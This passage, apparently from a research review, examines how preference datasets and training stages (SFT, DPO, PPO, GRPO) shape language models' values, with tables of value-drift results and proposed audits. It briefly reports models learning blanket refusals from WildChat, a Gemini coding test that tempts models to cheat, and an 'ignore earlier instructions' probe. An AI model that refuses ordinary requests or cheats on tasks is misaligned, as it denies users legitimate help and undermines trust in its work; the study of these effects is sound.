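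The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. Of 20 prompts, about 14 would concern the two dimensions. If Americans chose the default on 61% of those, and the prompts were split evenly, the average person's position on each dimension would rest on fewer than three choices. Someone who chose at random among the three remaining replies would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 over three choices. Some of the variety among people could therefore be noise. Each model's score averages many more prompts, which makes models look more uniform than people. But noise doesn't explain why the models all lean the same way.

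### How often an alternative appears

The coverage figures avoid these problems because they don't use people's scores. The researchers sampled four replies to each prompt independently from the same model, as developers often do when they collect comparisons. On average across models, 30% of these sets contained at least one survival-oriented reply and 15% contained at least one traditional reply, so an annotator who wanted a traditional reply would usually have had none to choose.

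Sampling more replies is an inefficient remedy. If each reply has the same chance $q$ of being traditional, a set of $n$ contains at least one with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Coverage of 15% with four replies implies that $q$ is about 4%. Reaching 60% would then take about 23 replies per prompt, and even that would not be enough if some prompts never produce a traditional reply. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help, and different words can still express the same values.

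The exact percentages depend on GPT-4o's labels, which matched the researchers' labels on the curated English replies 80% of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values and 89% for the other dimension. At that error rate, a figure as low as 15% could be far from the true value. The percentages also depend on the choice of prompts. The researchers picked the dimension for each prompt partly by how well it fitted Llama's default reply, which may have favoured prompts on which models lean one way.

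Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked a partly newer set of models the ten survey questions directly. All ten models that answered enough questions landed on the self-expression side, but four of them were on the traditional rather than the secular-rational side. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, as far as the distance between some countries. The lean towards self-expression therefore has broader support than the lean towards secular-rational values. A model's survey answers may also differ from the values in its everyday advice, which are the values that matter for preference data.

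### Do different models give the same answers?

Using several models may add less variety than expected. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, it describes the answers to a request for a metaphor about time as forming two clusters, one about rivers and one about weaving.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this overstates the case. Answers to the same prompt share vocabulary and format, so 20–32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original threshold for similarity. Actual pairs of answers passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. In a new sample from 15 models, 80.5% of responses compared time to a river, but the others used a wide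 range of images.

The same caution applies to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which compared 12 frontier models on an open-ended scientific task. On one set of papers, outputs from different providers had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated outputs from one model. Switching providers added little variety, but these scores measure how similar the texts are, not whether they agree on values.

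Preference training may cause some of the uniformity. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the loss of diversity to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty can turn a majority preference into near unanimity, as in the earlier example of religious and secular replies. If developers then use the trained model to write candidate answers for the next dataset, minority views may be missing from the answers annotators compare.

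### Asking for answers that differ

The models can write traditional replies but seldom do so by default. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. Independent sampling draws every reply from the same distribution:

$$\Pr(y_1,\dots,y_4 \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{4} \Pr(y_i \mid x)$$

When a model writes all four replies in one go, each depends on those before it:

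$$\Pr(y_1,\dots,y_4 \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{4} \Pr(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Writing the candidate answers together helps only if the model makes them different, so the researchers added the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Although the instruction doesn't name any value, coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values. The same judge assessed both methods, so its errors could produce this gap only if they were much more common on one method's sets of answers.

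For example, when a user writes that they are procrastinating and want to chat, four independent replies from GPT-4o all begin "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind. In the varied set, one reply offers to talk through the task, another suggests working on it for five minutes, and another says that life isn't all about productivity. These differences don't fit neatly into the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, which suggests that the method can bring out other values too.

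It still lacks replies expressing traditional values on 40% of prompts and replies expressing survival values on 47%. What counts as diverse depends on the model, so a value that it rarely associates with a request may remain absent.

### Whether training can use the difference

To test whether wider coverage helps, the researchers trained two Llama models on 5,463 opening prompts from PRISM. They compared three sources of candidate replies: independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o served as the annotator, always choosing the reply that best expressed one target value and breaking ties at random.

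They tried four ways of learning from these choices: SFT on the chosen replies, DPO after SFT, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) after SFT, and prompt-steering. Prompt-steering shows the model ten prompts with their chosen replies and leaves its weights unchanged. GRPO has the model write several replies and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here the score came from comparing each new reply with one from the dataset.

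The table shows how often, on 608 other prompts, GPT-4o judged that the adapted 70-billion-parameter model's reply expressed the target value more than the original model's reply did. A result of 50% means no change.

| Target value | Method | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prompt-steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
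| Traditional | SFT | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Traditional | DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Traditional | GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |
| Survival | Prompt-steering | 43.3% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| Survival | SFT | 52.2% | 60.0% | 78.4% |
| Survival | DPO | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Survival | GRPO | 57.3% | 62.2% | 88.4% |

Negatively correlated candidates gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases across both models and all four target values. They helped even with values that the models already favoured. For the smaller model, DPO's win rate for self-expression rose from 68% to 96% when negatively correlated candidates replaced independent samples from one model. This matches the mathematical prediction, since a value present in every reply is as hard to learn about as one that is always absent.

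Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the standard methods fail on independently sampled candidates. With PRISM's original replies, the three training methods reached win rates of 60–65% for survival values. The improvement was also modest for secular-rational values, where SFT on the larger model reached only 55%.

The GRPO results need careful interpretation because the researchers often used a stronger penalty against drifting from the starting model on the independent samples. They did this to stop the model from collapsing into refusals, but the penalty also limits how much the model can learn. The DPO results in the table all use the same penalty strength and still show a large gap.

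GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results. On 120 pairs labelled by hand, it scored 86% for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% for survival versus self-expression. The experiment tests whether training can pick up a consistent preference from each set of candidates, so it matters little whether GPT-4o classifies traditional values exactly right. Using the same model for both tasks would be a serious problem if the aim were to show that the trained models had become traditional in a sense people would recognise.

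Human annotators are less consistent and care about more than one value. They may reject a traditional reply because it is long, evasive or badly written, so the gain from real labels would probably be smaller. Some of the survey's traditional replies seem unlikely to appeal even to traditional people. One answers a question about how mitochondria became part of human cells by crediting "the divine hand". Replies like this create a measurable difference, but a religious biology teacher might still choose the scientific answer.

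### What Community Alignment gained and left out

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment in two rounds during 2025. Llama generated three varied replies and one default for the first turn of each conversation, and four varied replies for later turns. Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, and their instructions were to follow their own opinions instead of guessing what the company wanted. They explained 44% of their choices in writing.

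Movva and colleagues compared the result with PRISM, where replies differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Replies in Community Alignment differ more in content, including whether they discuss social justice or the environment. They think the sampling method probably explains this, because annotators for both datasets were asked to discuss something important to them. But 62,295 of Community Alignment's 90,256 conversations (69%) opened with a prompt that researchers had prepared, so the datasets differed in their prompts as well as their sampling.

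The researchers had Llama write those prompts and told it to avoid mental and physical health, politics, hate speech, and human and civil rights. These instructions excluded many topics related to justice and well-being from more than two thirds of the opening prompts, even though the dataset was designed to capture a wider range of values. Annotators could still raise these subjects in the remaining opening prompts and all the later ones, which they wrote themselves.

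Community Alignment therefore addresses a different shortage from the one Obi and colleagues found in their audit, which was a lack of conversations about rights. Its varied replies let people with different values express them, even when the subject is dinner or furniture. A dataset could fix either problem without fixing the other. Thousands of questions about evictions would teach a model little about competing views of fairness if every reply took the same position, and questions about furniture would teach it little about evictions, however varied the replies.

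The study also does not measure how much models' replies differ on justice. The models' lean towards self-expression suggests that they may usually agree on gender equality, but it is little evidence of how they would divide an inheritance or punish a theft. An auditor could measure the difference before paying for labels by generating two replies to each of 200 prompts about justice in the usual way and counting the pairs that take different positions. If about 10% differ, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether the collection needs more prompts, more varied replies or both.

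## Whether the distribution shapes the trained model

Zhang and colleagues shifted models' values by training them on replies that differed and on labels that always favoured the same value. In ordinary preference data, the replies may not differ and the labels may not consistently favour one value. To find out whether such data still shifts a model's values, researchers have to test the model before and after each stage of training, because an earlier stage may have caused a shift that seems to come from the preference data.

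### Tracking a stance through training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of their models at intervals during training and asked each copy the same 550 questions. GPT-4o reworded the opening messages of PRISM's values-guided conversations as questions and screened out any that didn't involve a disagreement about values. It would keep "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", for example, but not a question about the current immigration rate. The researchers kept 11 subjects, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty, and drew 50 questions on each.

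Each copy answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging over all questions $x$ and answers $y$ on a topic $T$ gives the model's position:

$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\,P(\text{support}),\; P(\text{neutral}),\; P(\text{oppose})\,\big]$$

The drift is the change in one of these three numbers over a stage of training. If support for immigration rises from 30% to 45%, the drift is 15 points. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 92% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93% of 25,000 answers.

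The test covers positions on contested issues. It can't measure how readily a model considers fairness when someone asks for help dividing a budget, which a shortage of comparisons about justice might be more likely to affect.

### Supervised fine-tuning comes first

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated.

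SFT changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 points within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supportive one by 15. These shifts resemble the stances in the datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

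A neutral response here may be a refusal rather than a balanced answer. Bhatia and colleagues looked at 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations, and 62% were refusals, so much of what the new models learned from GPT-3.5 was to decline to answer. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions about immigration.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports similar evidence from a much larger model family. The researchers applied Google's usual SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared them with the released models on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, a coding task that tempts models to cheat, and 50,000 real user prompts. The SFT-only models behaved much like the released ones. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn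 against assuming that it holds for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

The Gemini result means that an auditor who looks only at a developer's comparisons could miss the data that matters most. Human preferences could still have had an influence. If models that had already been through preference training wrote some of the SFT examples, a new model could learn those preferences by imitating the examples.

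Even the SFT data may be hard to audit for this purpose. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, from the same Google DeepMind team, reports that removing the examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. Other examples may also teach the trait.

### What public comparisons changed

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on 60,908 comparisons from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that does without the reference model and largely stops adjusting once the chosen response leads by a set margin. They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift". The changes in support after training on UltraFeedback were:

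| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 points | +7 points | +11 points |
| Immigration | +11 points | +2 points | +18 points |
| Climate action | +20 points | +1 point | +27 points |

"Minimal" fairly describes some of these figures, but not the 27-point rise in the last row, which is larger than the 15-point rise in support for immigration during SFT on Alpaca. Preference training generally changed stances less than SFT did, but the contrast is less sharp than the conclusion suggests.

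The researchers attribute the small changes to a small value gap. They measured it by comparing the stance of the chosen response with that of the rejected one:

$$d = \big\lVert\, p(y_c) - p(y_r)\, \big\rVert_2$$

Here $p$ is the list of three probabilities for a response. The distance is 0 if the two responses take the same stance, and about 1.41 if one certainly supports the topic and the other certainly opposes it. The distance was close to 0 for most pairs in both datasets. The responses differed mainly in length, tone and style, so a model could learn little about immigration or abortion from the labels.

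However, this distance has no direction. A dataset could contain many pairs with a large distance and still have little effect on a model if half the labels favoured support and half favoured opposition. An auditor should therefore also report which side the labels favour in the pairs that differ.

### Widening the gap

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made a dataset in which the gap was large. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF that related to the 11 topics, and had a Qwen model write one response supporting a position and one opposing it. They labelled the supporting response as chosen throughout one version of the dataset, and reversed every label in the other. The table shows how far the smallest Llama model, after SFT on WildChat, moved towards the chosen stance.

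| Topic | Chosen responses | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Supporting | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Opposing | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion | Supporting | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Opposing | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Climate action | Supporting | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action | Opposing | +4 | +57 | +2 |

With DPO, the same prompts and responses pushed the model in opposite directions depending only on the labels. This is strong evidence that comparisons can change a model's stance when the responses take different stances. It also weakens the researchers' suggestion that DPO moves a model only part of the way toward a chosen stance it rarely took before, since DPO made opposition the dominant stance on abortion.

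The differences between the algorithms are harder to interpret. The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. Each rate followed published recommendations for that method, but DPO's larger steps may explain some of its apparent strength. PPO's results also depended on the starting model. When the researchers started from a model trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 37 points, compared with 26 for DPO, and produced a 54-point shift on economic and social policy. The published figures for the Llama and Qwen models that started from Alpaca are identical on every topic, so one set is almost certainly a copying error. Even with that error, the results show that PPO can change a model's values.

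The results on racism cast doubt on the measurement. When the chosen responses opposed racism, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's measured support for racism by 18 points. GPT-4o probably counted some answers in favour of anti-racist measures as support for racism.

Pairs with a large gap don't have to be synthetic. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which one response was clearly closer to a given value. DPO on 4,000 such pairs moved models towards that value. But they had to drop 17 of their 66 initial values because the datasets contained too few suitable pairs. Some of that shortage came from their rule that no pair could be used for two values, which meant that the remaining 49 values alone required 196,000 pairs. A shortage of pairs for a value can therefore limit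 how well a dataset can be used to teach it, whether or not the shortage affects ordinary training.

### Why Olmo 3 changed more

Tests of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct seem to contradict the finding that preference training changes little. Olmo 3 is an open model, and its developers released the data and a copy of the model for every training stage. Researchers tested each copy on 43,960 requests, each involving an implicit choice between two of 265 values. They used a language model to judge how strongly each answer favoured either value, then a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into a ranking.

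The ranking of values changed substantially during both SFT and DPO but only slightly during the reinforcement learning that followed. Values such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma rose after SFT, which included examples made for safety training. They fell again after DPO, while values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose, and safety ranked low in the final model.

The results differ partly because the two tests measure different things. A ranking shows the order of values but not the distance between them, so a small change in behaviour can reorder values that were close together. Bhatia and colleagues measured the size of each change, but only on 11 political and moral topics.

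Refusals probably explain more of it. Refusing a request can express many of the values that rose and fell together in Olmo, so a model that becomes more willing to comply will appear to change many values at once. The stance test counts a refusal as neutral, so the same change would lower neutrality. With UltraFeedback, neutrality did fall, by 5 to 24 points, in all nine combinations of topic and algorithm that Bhatia and colleagues highlight. Their models may have undergone a milder version of Olmo's change, in which preference training made them more likely to answer but left the side they took mostly unchanged.

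This also fits the idea of a value gap, provided that each value in a dataset is treated as having its own gap. Two responses can take the same view of immigration while one complies with a dangerous request and the other refuses. LMArena voters and PKU-SafeRLHF annotators have strong but opposite preferences about such pairs. But nobody has measured the gaps in Olmo's comparisons with Bhatia and colleagues' method, so this explanation remains untested.

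The Olmo researchers also ran DPO on about 16,000 of the model's own comparisons, and then on the same pairs with the labels reversed. With reversed labels, the values associated with refusal rose, and the overall changes were larger than with the original labels. The labels therefore mattered, and pushing the model further towards safety was easier than undoing what SFT had taught it.

A small gap doesn't guarantee a small effect, though. When the researchers trained Olmo on the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, it became less safe, even though the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. They attribute this to the chosen responses, which came mostly from models of 2021 and 2022 and were still much less safe than Olmo's own would have been. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) supports this explanation, since it found that the quality of the chosen responses affects the result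 of DPO much more than the quality of the rejected ones. To predict a dataset's effect, an auditor should therefore compare the chosen responses with both the rejected responses and the model's own answers to the same prompts.

### When the mixture is uneven

The synthetic comparisons all favoured one side, but real annotators disagree, so it matters what a model learns from a mixture. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, came closest to testing this directly. They selected American opinion survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ, such as 200 on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. They then built 11 training sets, varying the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

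They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each mixture. Some had only SFT, and others had SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both. To score a model, the researchers counted the questions on which its answer matched each group's majority:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

If 70% of the training examples give the Democratic answer and the agreement score is 70%, the model reflects its data. If the score is 85%, the model has amplified the imbalance. On questions that the training data covered, all the models amplified the imbalance under every method.

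The pattern persisted when the researchers used the full probabilities instead of scoring only the most likely answer. Scoring only the most likely answer can exaggerate a slight preference, because a model that favours an option with 51% probability will choose it every time. The pattern was strongest when training ended with SFT or DPO and weakest when training ended with GRPO. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement stayed close to the proportion in the data. On questions the data did not cover, the models moved in the same direction but by less, and mixtures more lopsided than about 70 to 30 had little further effect.

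When Liu, Xu and colleagues added general tasks to dilute the opinion examples, the amplification remained under every method. A dataset of mostly requests for information could therefore still give a model a strong position on abortion if its few comparisons on the subject nearly all favor the same side. The balance of labels within a topic is a better guide to this effect than the topic's share of the dataset.

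The experiment also helps to explain why SFT has such influence, beyond the fact that it comes first. Imitation seems to overwrite an earlier leaning more easily than comparisons do, at least for multiple-choice answers. When the researchers gave models that already leaned towards one party a second round of SFT, a roughly balanced mixture brought every one of them back to the middle. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and strongly partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers.

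The first stage still affected the finished models. The researchers told these models to ignore earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer. Models that had leaned Democratic since the first stage switched on 14% of the relevant questions, while models that started neutral and became Democratic-leaning later switched on 39%. For Republican-leaning models, the figures were 2% and 10%. Two models can therefore give the same answers in an ordinary test but differ in how easily a user can change them.

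The researchers also had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three collections, covering common sense, exam subjects and primary-school mathematics, and then trained smaller models on the answers. In every case, the smaller models differed in the same direction as the original models when asked about political, educational or religious divides. Auditing the data by subject, as Obi and colleagues did, would put nearly all of those answers under information values and show no sign of a political leaning.

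All these experiments vary *whose* opinion the data represents. None varies how much of the data concerns justice as opposed to information.

### What the reward model already contains

A reward model is built from a language model, so it has learned something about values before it is trained on any comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. They also compared an earlier pair of models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

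Half of the 54 questions asked for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, and half for something bad, such as the worst thing ever. On the positive questions, the Llama models gave relatively higher rankings to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and the Gemma models to words about relationships, such as "family" and "friends". The pattern reversed on the negative questions, which fits the same leanings. The same difference appeared in the original language models before preference training.

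To see whether training on comparisons would remove the gap between Llama and Gemma, the researchers trained their own reward models on both with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mostly close the gap. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many.

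If the hand-labelled share is right, perhaps 5,300 of the comparisons in HH-RLHF concern justice. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 100,000 comparisons, because most of those had nothing specific to do with achievement or relationships. But if it takes that much data to even out a difference between two base models, how a reward model scores justice may still depend mostly on pretraining after a few thousand comparisons. Single-word answers are also very different from ordinary conversation, so the size of the effect on a finished chatbot is uncertain.

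Relying on pretraining isn't necessarily bad, because a reward model trained on few comparisons about justice may still recognise an unfair argument. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested five widely used reward models on pairs of statements about justice, one reasonable and one unreasonable. The models scored the reasonable statement higher in 84% to 91% of cases. They did less well on discrimination, with accuracy between 76% and 86%, and it was the weakest safety category for four of the five. The test also doesn't show whether the models would reward a useful answer to a tenant facing eviction.

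Different reward models can also share a leaning. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 demographic groups. The models varied a lot in how closely they matched people in general, but they tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. The comparison can't show whether the shared order came from preference data or pretraining.

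Training can also exaggerate preferences that are weak in the labels. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote responses to make them longer, more list-like, more jargon-heavy, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The average correlation between these features and people's choices was slightly negative (−0.12), while for a strong reward model the correlation was +0.36.

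The training data was part of the cause. When only one of two responses used jargon, annotators had chosen that response only slightly more often than not, 54% of the time. Yet on the rewritten pairs that differed in jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. When the researchers added comparisons in which a response full of jargon lost, the disagreement fell by 17 points. This is direct evidence that changing the comparisons changed the reward model, and similar evidence is missing for justice or well-being.

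Even a small preference in the data can matter, because a reward model can turn a 54% win rate for some feature into a much stronger rule. If annotators marginally prefer answers that leave out social criticism, as they did in Community Alignment, the trained model might leave it out far more consistently than they would want. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only style and manner, so whether moral values behave the same way remains open.

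### Human comparisons in current training

A skew in human comparisons can affect new models only if developers still use those comparisons. In open training recipes, other kinds of data have replaced much of them. Bhatia and colleagues note that in widely used preference datasets, language models often write the responses and an existing reward model often scores them. Olmo 3 went through SFT and DPO, but its final reinforcement learning used only tasks whose answers a program can check. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues describe a growing body of work that teaches values before or during SFT, using synthetic text that shows or describes how a model should behave.

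Human judgments can still influence models indirectly. The Skywork collection, which many open reward models use, combines several earlier datasets, including HelpSteer2, which humans annotated. A reward model trained on the collection can then label responses for another dataset, passing on the annotators' preferences and its own exaggerations of them. The results on smaller models trained from partisan teachers suggest that leanings can also pass to a model through responses that don't mention the subject.

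The leading companies keep their preference data private. The Gemini experiment is unusual because it isolates the effect of one training stage, but Google did not release the data. It would therefore be a mistake to use the contents of HH-RLHF to explain how a current commercial model behaves.

### The experiment that nobody has run

There is good evidence that when compared responses take opposite positions and the labels consistently favour one of them, DPO can move a model a long way towards that position. Reversing the labels reverses the effect. There is also good evidence that training on an uneven mixture of opinions can produce a model that is more uneven than its data.

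A model trained mostly on comparisons about information won't necessarily neglect justice, because anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared. A shortage of comparisons about justice could still leave a reward model poor at judging answers about it, but so far the evidence for this is indirect.

A direct test would rebalance one dataset by value and hold everything else fixed. HH-RLHF is large enough for a modest version. It has about 5,300 comparisons on justice, so a researcher could draw that many from each of the seven audit categories, for about 37,000 in total. The control would be 37,000 comparisons drawn at random, of which about 25,000 would concern information and 1,150 justice. Both sets would need the same balance of helpfulness and red-teaming tasks within each category. Otherwise, the rebalanced set would contain far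 more refusals, which might account for any difference between the trained models.

The researcher should also vary the value gap by making a copy of each set that keeps the prompts but replaces the responses with pairs that differ on the relevant value. This would give four datasets. If the share of topics matters by itself, the rebalanced set should change the model even with ordinary responses. If the gap matters more, replacing the responses should have a larger effect than rebalancing the prompts.

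Researchers should train the same starting model on each dataset, using both DPO and a reward model with PPO. They should repeat each method with several random seeds, at learning rates that produce a similar amount of overall change. The test questions should include ordinary requests in which fairness or well-being is relevant but the user doesn't mention it, such as drawing up a rota or replying to a late-paying tenant. A survey of the model's opinions would not show whether it neglects these values in such requests, which is the concern the audit raises.

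## Judging the distribution against different alignment goals

The rebalanced dataset in that experiment would give each of the seven audit categories a seventh of the comparisons. That suits an experiment, but there is no reason to think it is the right mix for a product. Calling justice under-represented at 3% implies that it ought to have some larger share, and Obi and colleagues never say what that share is. An auditor can make the standard explicit with a ratio:

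$$R_k = \frac{\text{share of value } k \text{ in the dataset}}{\text{share of value } k \text{ under the standard}}$$

Justice scores 0.22 in the hand-labelled sample of HH-RLHF when measured against equal shares. The right standard depends on the developer's goal, which may be a model that serves its users, follows the company's intentions, reflects the public's wishes or acts well when a mistake would be serious.

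### Serving users' requests

If a model exists to help its users, its training should prepare it for what they ask, so the preference data should be compared with real use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80%. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 40% of use is tasks such as drafting or planning, 11% is personal reflection, exploration and play, and the rest is asking for information or advice.

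By this standard, a dataset in which 67.7% of exchanges concern information has little wrong with it. The topics don't match the audit categories exactly, but many writing requests, like those in the InstructGPT data, would probably count as Wisdom/Knowledge.

Some of the rarer categories also look adequate. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that advice on relationships and feelings and personal reflection together account for 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations. Empathy & Helpfulness makes up 6.09% of the HH-RLHF sample, about three times that share. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* puts health at more than 5% of messages, and Well-being/Peace makes up 5.94% of the sample. These comparisons are rough because Obi and colleagues counted some health questions as information and included wealth and security in well-being. None of the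 published usage topics resembles justice, so its ratio is unknown.

The values in Claude's responses have a similar tilt. *Values in the Wild* began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and dropped the 56% in which the response rested mainly on facts. Practical and epistemic values still made up over half of the value expressions in the rest. But training had already shaped those responses, so using their values to judge training data would be circular.

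The values users stated themselves are better evidence. The most common was authenticity, in 3.8% of conversations, followed by efficiency and clarity. Even authenticity came up most often when people wanted help with marketing, fiction or career materials. Users stated no values in more than half of the conversations.

One weakness of this standard is that use changes. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts multimedia at 7.8% of messages, although guidance, writing and information are still the largest categories. Another weakness is that the figures cover only some users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use.

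A more basic problem is that copying the mix of requests isn't the best way to serve the people who make them. Suppose that the average error on topic $k$ falls in proportion to $1/n_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of comparisons on that topic, and that comparisons on one topic don't help with another. If $u_k$ is the topic's share of requests, a developer with a fixed budget should minimize

$$\sum_k \frac{u_k}{n_k}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad n_k \propto \sqrt{u_k}$$

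If two equally difficult topics make up 98% and 2% of requests, the rarer one should get 12.5% of the comparisons, because a hundred examples help more on a topic that has none than on one that already has almost a million. By the same rule, a 3.12% share of the data would suit a topic raised in about one request in a thousand.

In practice, comparisons on one topic often help with others, which weakens the case for extra examples of rare topics. But a dataset that exactly matches the mix of topics users raise probably still contains too little about the rare ones, even for a developer who cares only about the average user's satisfaction.

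### Following the developer's intentions

A company that is responsible for its model has some claim to decide how the model behaves. If the company has written down its intentions, an auditor can compare the labels with that document, and the share of data on each topic matters less.

Clifford and colleagues define two measures, coverage and accuracy. For each principle, a language model reads every comparison and votes for response A, response B or "not applicable". Coverage is the fraction of comparisons to which the principle applies, and accuracy is the fraction of those on which the vote matches the label. Suppose a rule against discrimination has a coverage of 2% and an accuracy of 55%. The low coverage might be harmless, but the low accuracy would be a serious problem, because the labels contradict the rule almost as often as they support it. Collecting more comparisons of the same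 kind wouldn't help.

By this standard, the near absence of justice from WebGPT Comparisons is a design choice, since OpenAI wanted a model that could answer questions. HH-RLHF is harder to judge because Anthropic mostly left "helpful" and "harmless" for its workers to interpret, leaving no detailed specification to check the labels against.

The main objection is that written principles don't settle many important cases. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A developer might want the model to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to reduce anxiety. Two annotators could follow these principles and still disagree. One who puts accuracy first may prefer a response that mentions depression and diabetes, while one who puts reducing anxiety first may prefer a reassuring response.

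Buyl and colleagues call this freedom alignment discretion. When they measured it in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, they concluded that annotators had too much of it and often used it arbitrarily. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that if annotators repeatedly choose helpfulness over a competing principle, helpfulness has priority in practice, whether or not the official list ranks it first. An auditor should therefore find the comparisons in which two principles favour different responses and count how often annotators favour each one. If a company ranks people's rights above convenience but its labels favour convenience, adding comparisons about rights could move the model further from what the company wants.

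The specification itself may also be flawed. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. One is for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Twelve leading models diverged substantially on over 70,000 of these requests.

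The researchers then had three language models judge whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification. The judges faulted all five on 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where the five strongly disagreed. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the same principles differently.

These requests were designed to be difficult, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. A failure by all five models could also reflect poor training, although the researchers found direct contradictions in the specification when they read the examples. For most values, they could tell one company's models from another's by the models' priorities. Priorities on social equity and justice were more mixed, so a company's specification may be an especially weak guide to how its models handle that subject.

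### Representing the public

Models also affect people who did not help write any specification, which is a reason to compare the data with what the public wants. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 PRISM participants in 75 countries wrote about how an AI should behave.

| What participants asked for | Share who asked for it |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
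| Helpfulness, friendliness or care | 23% |
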